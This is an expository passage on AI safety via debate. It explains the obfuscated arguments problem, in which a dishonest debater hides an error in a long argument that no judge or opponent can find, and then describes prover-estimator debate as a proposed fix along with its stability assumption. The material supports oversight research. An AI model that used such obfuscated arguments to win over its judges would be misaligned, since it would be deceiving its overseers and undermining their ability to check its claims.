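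In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described an obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater presents a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. Suppose n is the product of two large unknown primes and the first debater claims that n is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √n into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of n. Her opponent knows from a quick test that n is not prime, so one of the million claims must be false, but finding it would require factoring n.

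If the opponent challenges a range at random, he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one. The debaters can keep splitting the disputed range until only one number is left, and the judge will almost certainly find that it doesn't divide n. The judge also can't take the opponent's word that there must be an error somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. In this example, the judge could run the quick test himself, but many questions have no such test.

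The first debater doesn't need a secret key, because it is enough that her opponent can't find the error. She doesn't know where it is either.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability without having to say which is false. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. A prover who doesn't know where the error is can't exploit the estimator's ignorance of it. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

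The main assumption is that correct arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs a million independent claims to be true is not stable. If each claim has a 99.9999% probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%, but at 99.999% each, it drops to about 0.005%. An honest prover whose only argument is this fragile might lose despite being right. The proof doesn't show that every important true claim has a stable argument.
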